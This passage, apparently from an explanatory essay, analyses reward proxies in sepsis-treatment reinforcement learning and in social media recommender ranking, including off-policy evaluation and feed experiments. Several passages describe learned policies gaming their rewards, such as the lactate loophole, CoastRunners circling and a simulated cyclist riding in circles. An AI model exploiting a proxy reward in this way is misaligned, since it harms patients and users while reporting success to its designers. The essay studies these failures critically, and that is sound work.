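The SOFA score depends partly on the treatment. A patient on a high dose of a vasopressor such as noradrenaline gets 4 points for the cardiovascular system, while a patient with low blood pressure and no vasopressor gets 1. Stopping the drug can therefore improve the score by 3 points while the patient gets worse. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated patients for testing treatment policies, keeps lactate out of the reward and tracks it separately as a safety measure. Researchers could then detect a policy that improves its SOFA-based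 reward while lactate rises.

Another option is an early warning score such as the National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2), which adds up abnormalities in vital signs. Nurses record these anyway, so the score can be calculated often with little extra work. It is also easy to influence, because a vasopressor raises blood pressure whether or not the infection is under control. Subtracting the score in every time window creates a further problem, because a long illness then accumulates more penalties than an early death. If the score is scaled from 0 to 1, a patient who stays at 0.5 for 18 windows loses 9 points, while one who dies after two windows at that score loses 1. The final reward for survival has to be large enough to outweigh that difference.

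The newest approach learns the reward from doctors' notes. A discharge summary describes how well treatment worked, what complications followed and the patient's condition on leaving, much of which no single score captures. The drawback is that the reward then depends on what doctors chose to write and how a language model interprets it.

### A common formula and its loophole

Raghu and colleagues introduced a formula that combines survival, SOFA and lactate. In each window the policy receives

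r = −0.025 × u − 0.125 × (change in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(change in lactate),

where u is 1 if the SOFA score is above zero and has not changed, and 0 otherwise. At the end it receives +15 if the patient survived and −15 if not. The function tanh follows small changes closely and levels off at 1 for large ones, so the lactate term can never exceed 2 in either direction. Raghu and colleagues wanted to stop an occasional large swing in lactate from drowning out the reward for survival.

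That cap creates a loophole. Two patients could have the same SOFA scores throughout, while one's lactate stays at 2 and the other's jumps to 5 and then falls by one unit per window.

| Window | Steady lactate | Reward | Spiking lactate | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | | 2 | |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 | −1.99 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | +1.52 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | +1.52 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | +1.52 |
| Total | | 0 | | +2.58 |

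The jump subtracts 1.99 from the reward and the three falls add 4.57, a net gain of 2.58, so the patient who got worse and slowly recovered scores higher than the one who stayed stable. Survival scores 30 points more than death. If later rewards are not discounted, a policy could gain from causing the jump even if that raised the risk of death by up to 2.58 / 30, or 8.6 percentage points.

This result comes from the formula's arithmetic, not from observing a trained policy. To exploit the loophole, a policy would need doses that reliably make lactate jump and then fall slowly. A milder version works without a spike. If a patient arrives with a lactate of 5, bringing it down to 2 in one window earns 1.99, while taking three windows earns 4.57. The formula therefore rewards slow recovery more than fast recovery, and doses plausibly affect how fast lactate clears.

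The weights are odd too. The reward penalizes a one-unit rise in lactate as much as a 12-point rise in SOFA, which is half the scale. The 0.025 penalty is meant to discourage high SOFA scores, but it is the same whether the score stays at 2 or at 20.

Other researchers have kept the formula's general form and sometimes its numbers. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) adopts the weights of Raghu and colleagues. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) subtracts one point for each one-point rise in SOFA, eight times their penalty, and sets the final reward at ±25. *medDreamer* (2025) uses weights set by clinicians but has the same loophole because it keeps the tanh of the change in lactate.

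### Closing the loop

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential-based rewards, under which the boat in CoastRunners would have gained nothing by circling, leave the best policy unchanged. If Φ(s) is the potential of state s, the designer adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for a move from s to s′. The discount γ is a number, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for slightly less. Over a whole stay, each potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. If the potential is zero at every ending, all that remains is −Φ of the starting state. The patient's condition on arrival fixes that amount before the policy has done anything, so no choice of treatment can raise it.

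The problem arose outside medicine first. Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. The sepsis formula does penalise moves in the wrong direction, but it penalises large ones too little.

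Applying tanh to the level of lactate instead of the change fixes this. Let Φ = −2 × tanh(lactate / 5), and let the reward for each step be the change in Φ, ignoring the discount for simplicity. The jump from 2 to 5 now subtracts 0.76, and the three falls add the same amount back. A fast recovery receives the same total reward as a slow one. No single step can add or subtract more than 2, so the repaired formula keeps the cap that Raghu and colleagues wanted.

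The designer must still set the potential to zero at both discharge and death. Otherwise the last step adds a bonus for finishing with low lactate, which changes the goal. Shaping doesn't change which policy is best under the original reward, so it can't correct for something that reward leaves out. If the reward is survival to discharge, shaping helps the algorithm find a policy that gets patients to discharge alive, whatever happens to them afterwards. A designer who cares about kidney damage must include it in the original reward.

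For the same reason, using only such differences as the reward changes what the policy is trained to achieve. *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trains a model to predict each patient's risk of death and rewards every fall in that risk, measured on a logarithmic scale. Discounting aside, a spike followed by recovery earns nothing extra. But with no separate reward for survival, the total is the improvement in predicted risk between the first window and the last. A policy could earn it by improving the readings that the predictor relies on without improving the patient's chances of survival.

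### Why a high estimated return is not a clinical result

Researchers cannot try each new policy on patients, so they use off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a policy would have performed from records of what doctors did. One common method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose doctors acted as the new policy would. Write π(a | s) for the probability that the new policy chooses action a in state s, and b(a | s) for the probability that doctors chose it. A patient's weight is the product, over all decisions in the stay, of

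π(a | s) / b(a | s).

The estimate is the weighted average of the rewards. If the policy is twice as likely as the doctors to choose the recorded dose, that decision doubles the patient's weight. After 18 such decisions in a row, the patient's weight is 2¹⁸ = 262,144, so a few patients can determine the result.

Another approach is to build a model of how patients respond and run the policy on it. This gives steadier estimates but fails if the model is wrong. Doubly robust methods combine the two approaches. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, recommends reporting several estimates, but warns that agreement among them does not show that their shared assumptions are true.

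The most troublesome shared assumption is that the records contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' outcomes. Suppose 200 patients look alike in the database, but doctors at the bedside can see that 100 of them are severely ill. A vasopressor would cut the risk of death from 50 to 40 percent in the severe cases and from 10 to 5 percent in the mild ones. Doctors give it mostly to the severe cases.

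| Patients | Number | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Severe, given the drug | 80 | 32 |
| Mild, given the drug | 20 | 1 |
| Severe, not given the drug | 20 | 10 |
| Mild, not given the drug | 80 | 8 |

In the records, 33 percent of patients who received the drug died, compared with 18 percent of those who did not. Off-policy evaluation would therefore estimate 18 percent mortality for a policy of never giving the drug and 33 percent for a policy of always giving it. True mortality is 30 percent if the drug is never given and 22.5 percent if it always is, so the evaluation ranks the policies backwards. A larger database would make the estimates more precise without correcting the ranking. The reward does not cause this error, since survival is what the patients want.

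The same problem affects a popular graph in this literature, which plots mortality against the gap between the doctors' doses and the policy's. Raghu and colleagues found that, among patients with medium SOFA scores, mortality was lowest when the doctors' doses matched the policy's. That could mean that the policy's doses are good, or that the policy recommends modest doses, which doctors give to patients who were likely to live anyway. For patients with the highest SOFA scores, agreement with the policy was not associated with the best outcomes, and Raghu and colleagues advise against relying on the policy for these patients.

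Treatments that are rare in the records also cause problems. *Towards Effective Patient Simulators* (Liventsev, Härmä and Petković, 2021) discusses GYMIC, a simulated sepsis patient that other researchers had built from hospital records, with a reward based on SOFA and lactate. Some treatments appeared only a few times in the records and happened to end well every time, so in the simulator they became "silver bullets" that guaranteed recovery, though they are risky in real life. Simulation works better where scientists understand the physiology well enough to write it down, as with the simulated insulin patients that Pan and colleagues used.

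A recent test of the AI Clinician shows how much the choice of estimate matters. In *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran it as a baseline on 725 held-out stays and also counted dangerous overdoses, using rules based on expert practice.

| Measure | Doctors | AI Clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted importance sampling | 5.27 | 9.94 |
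| Doubly robust estimate | 5.06 | 5.98 |
| Importance sampling, weighted decision by decision | 10.82 | 9.88 |
| Decisions that followed sepsis guidelines | 94.76% | 87.24% |
| Decisions that were overdoses | 0.19% | 2.34% |

The AI Clinician scores nearly twice as high as the doctors on one estimate, slightly higher on another and lower on the third. It also recommends overdoses about twelve times as often as they do, so the highest estimate alone doesn't show that it is ready for a trial.

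Wu and colleagues' own system, a language model that consults a simulated patient before choosing a dose, beat the doctors on all three estimates and recommended fewer overdoses than the doctors gave. This retrospective result is better, but it comes from the same kind of records. Even a perfect estimate of return would only show how well a policy does on its reward. If a policy was trained on the formula with the lactate loophole, a high return could include points for slow recoveries.

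### Comparing rewards in 2026

Comparing rewards is harder than comparing policies trained on the same reward, because each policy has an advantage when scored by the reward it was trained on. Two research teams studied this problem in 2026 and reached different conclusions about survival-only rewards.

Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, had language models write reward functions for three tasks: treating sepsis (7,501 patients), setting ventilators (2,168) and dosing dialysis (857). Their method, medR, gives each state a potential based on how close the patient's readings are to normal, with less weight on old measurements, and subtracts a penalty for heavier treatment. The researchers generated many candidate functions and kept the one that best balanced three checks, including how well the reward tracked survival and organ failure in the records. They then trained policies on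 medR and on simpler rewards, and scored all the policies by weighted importance sampling, with scores closer to zero being better.

| Reward used in training | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (doctors' recorded decisions) | −54.50 | −56.94 | −87.61 |
| Survival alone | −45.34 | −31.06 | −34.95 |
| Step-by-step measures alone | −13.12 | −24.97 | −38.97 |
| Survival plus step-by-step measures | −17.73 | −24.30 | −35.57 |
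| medR, written by GPT-4 | −12.37 | −18.96 | −34.73 |

The policy trained only on survival did worst of the learned policies in sepsis and ventilation. Xu and colleagues conclude that survival is too noisy to train on and that designers should use it only to check rewards. In dialysis, however, the survival-only policy came second, and the uncertainty is too large to distinguish it from medR. In sepsis, medR's lead over a reward based only on SOFA is also within the margin of error.

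The score used to rank the policies is doubtful for two reasons. First, Xu and colleagues scored every policy with a reward written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1. That reward may well be more like medR's than like a simple +100 or −100 for survival, which would favour medR. Second, the score puts the doctors last in all three tasks, far below policies that the researchers themselves consider poor. It seems more likely that the score misses things doctors attend to, or that the records distort it, than that the doctors were really that bad.

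medR used survival to choose among the candidate rewards, so the result does not show that designers can ignore survival. medR's potentials also cancel over a stay, as in any shaping scheme, leaving the patient's measured condition at the end of the record, adjusted for time, minus a penalty for treatment. That is a reasonable proxy, but a policy could still score well on it even if its patients die the week after the record ends.

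*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) derives its reward from discharge summaries instead of using a common reward score. A language model used the summaries for 25,370 intensive care stays to rate each stay from 1 (a sudden, possibly preventable death) to 5 (survival with good recovery). On a sample of 150 summaries, the model agreed with three clinicians about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another. The researchers then trained a reward function to give higher totals to better-rated stays.

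They used the same algorithm to train policies on this reward, on survival alone, on SOFA plus lactate and on NEWS2. For each policy, they measured how far the doctors' doses were from its recommendations, and whether patients did worse as the gap grew. They adjusted for age, other illnesses and several measures of initial severity.

The notes-based policy did about as well as the others on mortality. Larger departures from it were associated with a higher risk of death (coefficient 0.48, compared with about 0.50 for both the survival-only and the SOFA-lactate policies). The notes-based policy did better on recovery. Each standard deviation of departure from it was associated with 0.84 fewer days free of organ support in the first week, the strongest association of any policy. The ranking held in a separate set of 4,404 patients from Amsterdam, though the effects were smaller.

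So a reward based on survival alone looked poor in Xu and colleagues' study but respectable in Tan and colleagues', at least for keeping patients alive. Much of the difference is probably due to how they judged it. Xu and colleagues used another reward function, while Tan and colleagues used recorded deaths and recoveries, which are closer to the intended goal. This makes Tan and colleagues' comparison more informative, although it has its own problems.

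Some of its results follow partly from the study's design. Tan and colleagues report that doctors who departed from the notes-based policy gave more fluids and vasopressors. If a policy recommends low doses, the doctors who depart from it are mostly those who gave high ones, so the finding is weak evidence about whether the low doses were right. The summaries given to the language model also included where each patient went after discharge, so the resulting reward unsurprisingly tracks discharge destination well. A random policy showed only weak links with outcomes, which rules out some errors. A policy that always recommended the lowest dose would have been a tougher comparison, because it would also match the decisions of doctors treating the mildest cases. Tan and colleagues treat their results as associations, not effects of treatment.

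A reward that leaves out survival altogether can produce a treatment policy associated with more deaths. In *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026) used records of 47,144 stays to train one policy to reduce pain and another to reduce both pain and deaths up to 30 days after discharge. Closer agreement between doctors' doses and the pain-only policy was associated with less reported pain but slightly more deaths (a correlation of 0.119). Closer agreement with the joint policy was associated with less pain and fewer deaths (−0.316).

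The pain-only policy gave more opioids to patients with many other illnesses, while the joint policy gave them fewer. Those higher doses may have been dangerous, or the pain-only policy may simply have copied the way doctors treat very sick patients. In the second case, patients whose treatment matched the policy would be those already likely to die. The researchers acknowledge that old records cannot show which explanation is right. The study still gives designers a reason to count deaths after discharge. Xu and colleagues instead stopped counting at the end of intensive care, because they feared that including deaths 60 days later would wrongly count against treatment that had stabilised patients. Both concerns are legitimate, since a short horizon misses delayed harm and a long one includes deaths that the treatment did not cause.

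Zhao suggests treating this sensitivity as a finding. If a small change in the reward produces a very different policy, the researchers do not yet know what to optimise, and they should not pick the version with the highest score.

### From records to patients

Zhao arranges the evidence for a healthcare policy as a ladder, in which each rung depends on those below it.

| Rung | Question | Typical evidence |
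|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the problem match real clinical decisions? | Clinicians' review of the states, actions and reward |
| Identification | Can old records support the comparison? | Checks for missing data, rare treatments and hidden differences between patients |
| Estimation | Does the policy appear to improve outcomes? | Several off-policy estimates, with their uncertainty |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Other hospitals, patient groups and reward weights |
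| Prospective study | Does it help in actual care? | Silent trials and controlled rollouts |
| Lifecycle | Does it keep helping? | Monitoring and repeated review |

Most of the sepsis studies are at the middle stages of evaluation, and their reward formulas suggest that many moved past the first stage too quickly. Liu and colleagues found in 2020 that nobody had yet evaluated a reinforcement learning policy prospectively in intensive care. Zhao's review, which covers the literature through 2025, still describes healthcare reinforcement learning as having many policies but little evidence from actual use.

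The most prominent recent study, published in *JAMA* in 2025 by Kalimouttou and colleagues, used reinforcement learning to study when to start vasopressin, a second vasopressor, in septic shock. It addresses a narrower question than the AI Clinician did, which makes its result easier to turn into a rule that doctors could follow and a trial could test. But its model also learned from past records, so the study can justify a trial but not replace one.

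Reinforcement learning has come closer to use with patients in settings where mistakes matter less. Zhao points to HeartSteps, a line of research on phone prompts that encourage physical activity, which helped to establish trials that randomise each prompt. Because prompts are assigned at random rather than by a doctor's judgement, such trials can show whether a prompt works. Their weakness is that the reward usually measures what people do shortly after a prompt, and walking more that afternoon does not necessarily lead to better health a year later.

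None of these studies documents a patient harmed by a learned treatment policy. The sepsis and sedation studies could not have, because their policies only made recommendations for patients whose treatment had already ended. The evidence of danger consists of flawed formulas, recommended overdoses and correlations with death in old records. It justifies caution about using these policies, but it is much weaker than the evidence on the cost-based model in the previous case, which health systems were already using to select patients.

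An inexpensive next step would be a silent trial, in which the policy runs on current patients but doctors do not see its recommendations. Researchers can then count, without putting anyone at risk, how often it proposes an extreme dose. A silent trial cannot show whether following the advice would save lives. To find that out, researchers need to randomise whether doctors receive the advice and measure survival and lasting organ damage directly, whatever reward they used in training.

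## Choosing what a recommender system counts as success

Nearly everyone accepts survival as the measure of success for a sepsis policy, but designers must wait to observe it. Recommender systems choose the posts, videos or products that each user sees. Their designers receive large amounts of data within seconds, but little of it records whether a person was glad to have seen something.

Social media platforms typically start by predicting the chance that a user will take each of several actions on a post, such as liking it, sharing it or commenting. The system multiplies each chance by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals. In symbols,

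score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ,

where p₁ is the predicted chance of the first action and w₁ is its weight. Engineers call the recorded actions engagement signals. Twitter's system predicted ten of them in April 2023, including replies, retweets and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*.

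A company can check its predictions against what users do, but it can't check the weights this way because they express a judgement about how much each action is worth. Companies often choose between rankings with A/B tests, which show different versions to randomly chosen users and compare the results. Someone still has to decide which result matters, and if they choose time spent on the platform, the test relies on a proxy just as the formula did.

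### From clicks to watch time

YouTube at first favoured videos that attracted many clicks. A click reflects what a viewer hopes to see based on the title and thumbnail, so uploaders could get their videos recommended by making both misleading. In 2012 YouTube began to favour watch time instead, the number of minutes people spend on a video.

Suppose a video promises a celebrity's secret. Ten percent of the people who see its thumbnail click on it, and they watch for half a minute on average. Four percent click on a second video, a bicycle repair lesson, and they watch for six minutes on average. Ranking by clicks would put the celebrity video first, but ranking by watch time would put the repair lesson first, because it averages 0.04 × 6 = 0.24 minutes of viewing each time YouTube shows the thumbnail, against 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 minutes for the celebrity video.

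Watch time is a better proxy because it also depends on what happens after the click. But an uploader can raise it by stretching a four-minute explanation to twelve minutes, and it also counts time when the viewer is asleep.

### Five points for a reaction

Facebook tried to reward stronger signs of interest. In 2016 it added five emoji reactions (love, haha, wow, sad and angry) to the like button. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a *Washington Post* article that drew on leaked company documents, reported that Facebook's ranking counted each reaction as five likes from 2017. Facebook had noticed that people were talking to each other less on the platform. It reasoned that a reaction "took an extra step" beyond a like and so showed that a post had made a greater impression (quoted in Nieman Lab, 2021). In January 2018 the company announced that the feed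 would favour "meaningful social interactions", which it measured by the weighted actions.

Two invented posts show what the weight can do. Post A is a friend's holiday photograph and Post B is an inflammatory political story.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of an angry reaction | Score with anger weighted 5 | Score with anger weighted 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 20% | 1% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Post B | 5% | 8% | 0.45 | 0.05 |

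With the original weight of 5 on anger, Post B ranks first, although readers are four times as likely to like Post A. Setting that weight to zero reverses the order. The two posts tie at a weight of about 2.1, so a cut from 5 to 3 would still have left Post B first.

Facebook's researchers found in 2018 that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation, "civic toxicity" and low-quality news, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the leaked documents. Surveys also showed that users disliked seeing the angry emoji on their own posts. The company reduced the emoji's weight in its ranking, which limited the spread of those kinds of posts, and by October 2021 had cut it to zero. A separate 2019 report, described by Nieman Lab, found that the shift to meaningful interactions had pushed up articles on divisive subjects such as abortion, religion and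 guns.

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the *Post*'s article dwelt on anger when all five new reactions carried the same weight. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" affected the ranking of far more posts. These are fair objections to the idea that Facebook set out to reward anger, but they don't show that the weight was harmless. A ranking depends on the differences between posts, so if most angry reactions fall on a small group of political stories, those stories gain a great deal even though angry reactions are rare across the platform.

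Some of Facebook's other weights were far larger. According to the same summary, posts with live video could receive up to 600 times the weight of other posts, until the company capped the multiplier at 60 after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. With a multiplier of 600, a live video that scored 0.01 before weighting would rank above an ordinary post with a score of 5. Scores also had no upper limit, so a very popular post could stay near the top even after a penalty.

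The weight Facebook gave the angry reaction looks like a proxy fault, because the company changed it after learning of its effects. Other decisions look more like a conflict of aims. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) reports that Facebook temporarily changed its ranking after the 2020 election to reduce voter-fraud misinformation, and that some employees say it withdrew these safeguards to promote growth. If they are right, the company knew how to reduce the harm but put growth first.

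### When people use more and benefit less

Designers who measure success by likes or watch time assume that people do what they want to do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, drop this assumption. They imagine a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away.

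Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen, and if the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without deciding to. Otherwise the considered self chooses whether to stay. It also decides whether to open the app, taking into account how long the impulsive self is likely to keep scrolling. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the considered self's preferences as the person's real ones.

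Four numbers describe a session. An item is worth v on average while the considered self is still interested, and it takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, the considered self stays interested with probability q. The impulsive self keeps going with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's "moreishness". The user spends an average of 1/(1 − q) items gaining v − W from each, then scrolls through a further p/(1 − p) items after losing interest, at a loss of W on each. The expected session length T and net benefit S are therefore

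T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If S would be negative, the considered self stays away and both become zero. In an example with v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the platform makes its content steadily more moreish.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

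The company sees sessions double in length and then sees the user leave abruptly, but it never sees the last column. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in general, when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises session length leaves the user with no benefit.

Longer sessions can also reflect a greater benefit to the user. Suppose the platform leaves p at zero and raises q to 0.875 by finding content that holds the considered self's interest for longer. Sessions then last eight items, as in the third row, but the benefit is 8 instead of 2, so the platform can't distinguish the two cases by session length alone.

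Removing everything compelling would be a mistake too, because people often enjoy what tempts them. If v rises with moreishness, say v = 2 + 0.8p, the user does best at p = 0.5, with six items and a benefit of 6. A platform that keeps pushing for longer sessions reaches 13.6 items at p ≈ 0.9, where the benefit is again zero. Engagement is therefore a reasonable guide to the user's benefit up to a point, but the designer has to find that point without being able to observe S.

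The platform in this model aims to make its users happy, so the harm comes entirely from a bad proxy. Kleinberg and colleagues show that such harm is possible but don't measure how common it is. Their model also holds people's tastes fixed, although recommendations may change them. The most useful lesson for designers may be to track return visits, because the considered self decides whether to open the app. But users in the table keep returning until their benefit reaches zero, so a fall in visits is a late warning.

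### What engagement ranking puts in the feed

In a study published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025, Milli and colleagues tested whether people want what an engagement ranking shows them. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected, for each person, the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated the tweets in random order.

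The tweets Twitter selected expressed more anger than the chronological ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24). They also left readers angrier (0.27) and with a worse opinion of their political opponents (0.17). Both sets came from the same person's account, so people's choice of whom to follow can't alone explain the difference.

Users slightly preferred Twitter's selection overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection by 0.18 standard deviations. The study suggests that engagement was a tolerable proxy for what users wanted from most of the feed but a poor one for political tweets, where even an angry reply counts as a success.

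The study has limits. It captured each feed at single moments, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. People also don't normally stop to rate every tweet. Participants may have found some of the accounts they followed through earlier recommendations, which would make the two feeds more alike and understate the ranking's influence.

More recent data from X (Twitter until 2023) show a similar bias towards popular material. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared the first 100 posts in several hundred users' algorithmic and chronological feeds. Posts in the algorithmic feeds averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological feeds. News organisations supplied 11 percent of posts in the algorithmic feeds and 27 percent in the chronological feeds, while entertainment accounts supplied 52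 percent and 42 percent respectively.

### Effects on hostility between parties

A feed full of angry posts might change how people feel about their political opponents. Researchers usually measure this with affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people rate their own party and the other one on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users before the 2024 US election. Participants installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds as they loaded. A language model flagged political posts that expressed at least four of eight kinds of antidemocratic or partisan hostility, such as support for political violence. After three days without changes, the extension moved flagged posts down for some participants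 and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

Participants who saw fewer of these posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The first estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from 0.2 to 4.1, but the two effects are in opposite directions, as expected if the posts caused them. Reducing exposure also lowered anger by 5 points and sadness by 4, on 100-point scales, when the extension asked people during browsing, but these effects had disappeared by the final survey.

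This experiment shows that hostile posts can make people more hostile, but not how much the engagement objective contributes, because the researchers chose which posts to move. Political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but the flagged ones attracted no more than milder political posts did. Ranking by engagement might therefore spread hostility mainly because it promotes political posts in general.

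The largest experiments took place during the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, on studies published in 2023. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of users to chronological feeds for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political knowledge, polarisation and other main attitudes didn't change significantly.

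Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested the theory that people become extreme because they hear only from their own side (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*). For 23,377 Facebook users, the researchers cut the share of posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups from about 54 to 36 percent. This had no detectable effect on eight measures of political attitudes, including affective polarisation, after up to three months.

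Bagchi and colleagues dispute the conclusions that can be drawn from the chronological-feed study by Guess and colleagues. Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election, which the study did not report, so the control group used a feed that Facebook was altering during the experiment. Guess and colleagues found 40.9 percent less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. In separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24 percent at around the same time, so the emergency changes may explain much of the difference.

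The criticism is strongest against any claim that Facebook's normal ranking protects people from misinformation. It is weaker against the finding on polarisation, since Bagchi and colleagues did not measure attitudes. Even so, a control feed with less misinformation than usual is a poor test of the usual feed. The two datasets also differ in dates and definitions, so subtracting 24 from 40.9 would not give a meaningful figure. In defence of the collaboration, the lead academics controlled the analysis and Meta had no power to block publication.

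The newest large experiment suggests that the effects are real but small. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings, which a browser extension applied on Facebook, Reddit and X at once from September 2024 to February 2025. Across all five rankings, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the thermometer gap narrowed by 1.5 degrees. The researchers found no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence.

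An effect of that size is easy to miss. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only changes of 0.12 standard deviations or more, over four times what Stray and colleagues found, so the two results don't conflict. The experiments also changed different things. Cutting posts from like-minded sources removes family photographs as well as political insults, and politics made up only 6.9 percent of what the median Facebook user saw. In the X experiment, which excluded people who saw little politics, politics made up 32 percent.

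The small effect could also be due to chance. Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes. If none had changed and the tests were independent, there would be a 40 percent chance of at least one significant result at the 5 percent level. But they chose their measures in advance, and the result fits those of similar experiments. They compare the effect with the growth of the thermometer gap in the United States, which has been about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades. That growth began long before social media, so feeds are probably not its only cause.

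### Why switching the algorithm off may change little

The chronological-feed study removed an algorithm that people had already used for years. Gauthier and colleagues tested both switching the algorithm off and switching it on. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 X users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, chosen at random. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment switched the algorithm on for some of them.

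| Outcome, in standard deviations | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.140 | −0.055 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.111 | +0.035 |
| All views on policy and current news (higher is more conservative) | +0.124 | +0.017 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | −0.004 | +0.002 |
| Low well-being | +0.033 | +0.010 |

Only the first three effects of switching on the algorithm are statistically significant. Participants who switched it on became more likely to reject the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and less favourable to Ukraine's president. They also began to follow a greater number of conservative activists. If they had then returned to a chronological feed, it would have contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Turning off an algorithm doesn't change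 which accounts a person follows, which may be why the Meta experiment found no political effect.

However, people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from those who kept the default. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but they could not adjust for a trait such as a strong wish for control, which might affect both the choice of feed and the response to it.

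It is also unclear whether the engagement objective caused the shift. Conservative posts may have attracted more clicks, or X may have favoured them for other reasons. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, before Elon Musk bought the company, so his ownership can't be the whole explanation. Some readers will not regard a move to the right as a harm, but a ranking formula can evidently change political opinion without changing polarisation or well-being, and a company that monitors only those two would miss the change in opinion.

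Together, the experiments show that engagement ranking can select political posts that people say they don't want, and that hostile posts make readers angrier for a while. They also support a small effect on hostility between parties. They don't show that ranking causes political violence or makes adults less happy, and they hardly address compulsive use or harm to children.

Better evidence will be hard to get. Platforms increasingly restrict researchers' access to their data, according to *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026). Researchers can use browser extensions without a platform's permission, but the extensions in these experiments could not alter feeds in phone apps, where people do most of their scrolling.

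### Other measures of success

The most obvious alternative is to ask people what they want. Milli and colleagues reordered roughly twenty tweets for each participant by whether that participant wanted to see more tweets like them. The resulting top ten contained less anger and less partisan hostility than Twitter's selection. But nearly all the reduction came from dropping tweets by the other side, including attacks on the participant's own party, while attacks on the participant's opponents stayed about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and the share of tweets from the participant's own side did not increase.

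Survey answers are also scarce. A user who sees 200 posts a day and answers one question a week rates one post in 1,400. The platform must train a model to predict the other 1,399 answers, and the prediction becomes a new proxy with its own errors. Users may describe the person they would like to be and ask for documentaries they never watch. If creators learn that a "show me more like this" button affects ranking, they will ask their followers to press it, as they already do with likes.

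Quality signals rely on outside judgement instead. One ranking in the 2024–25 experiment added posts from 95 news outlets that experts rated as credible, matched to each user's interests, up to 15 percent of the feed. It reduced polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations, the largest effect that Stray and colleagues report for a single ranking. Users also reported worse experiences (by 0.068) and knew no more about the news. Somebody has to draw up the list of outlets and defend it against charges of bias, and an outlet on the list can lower its standards, at least until the next review.

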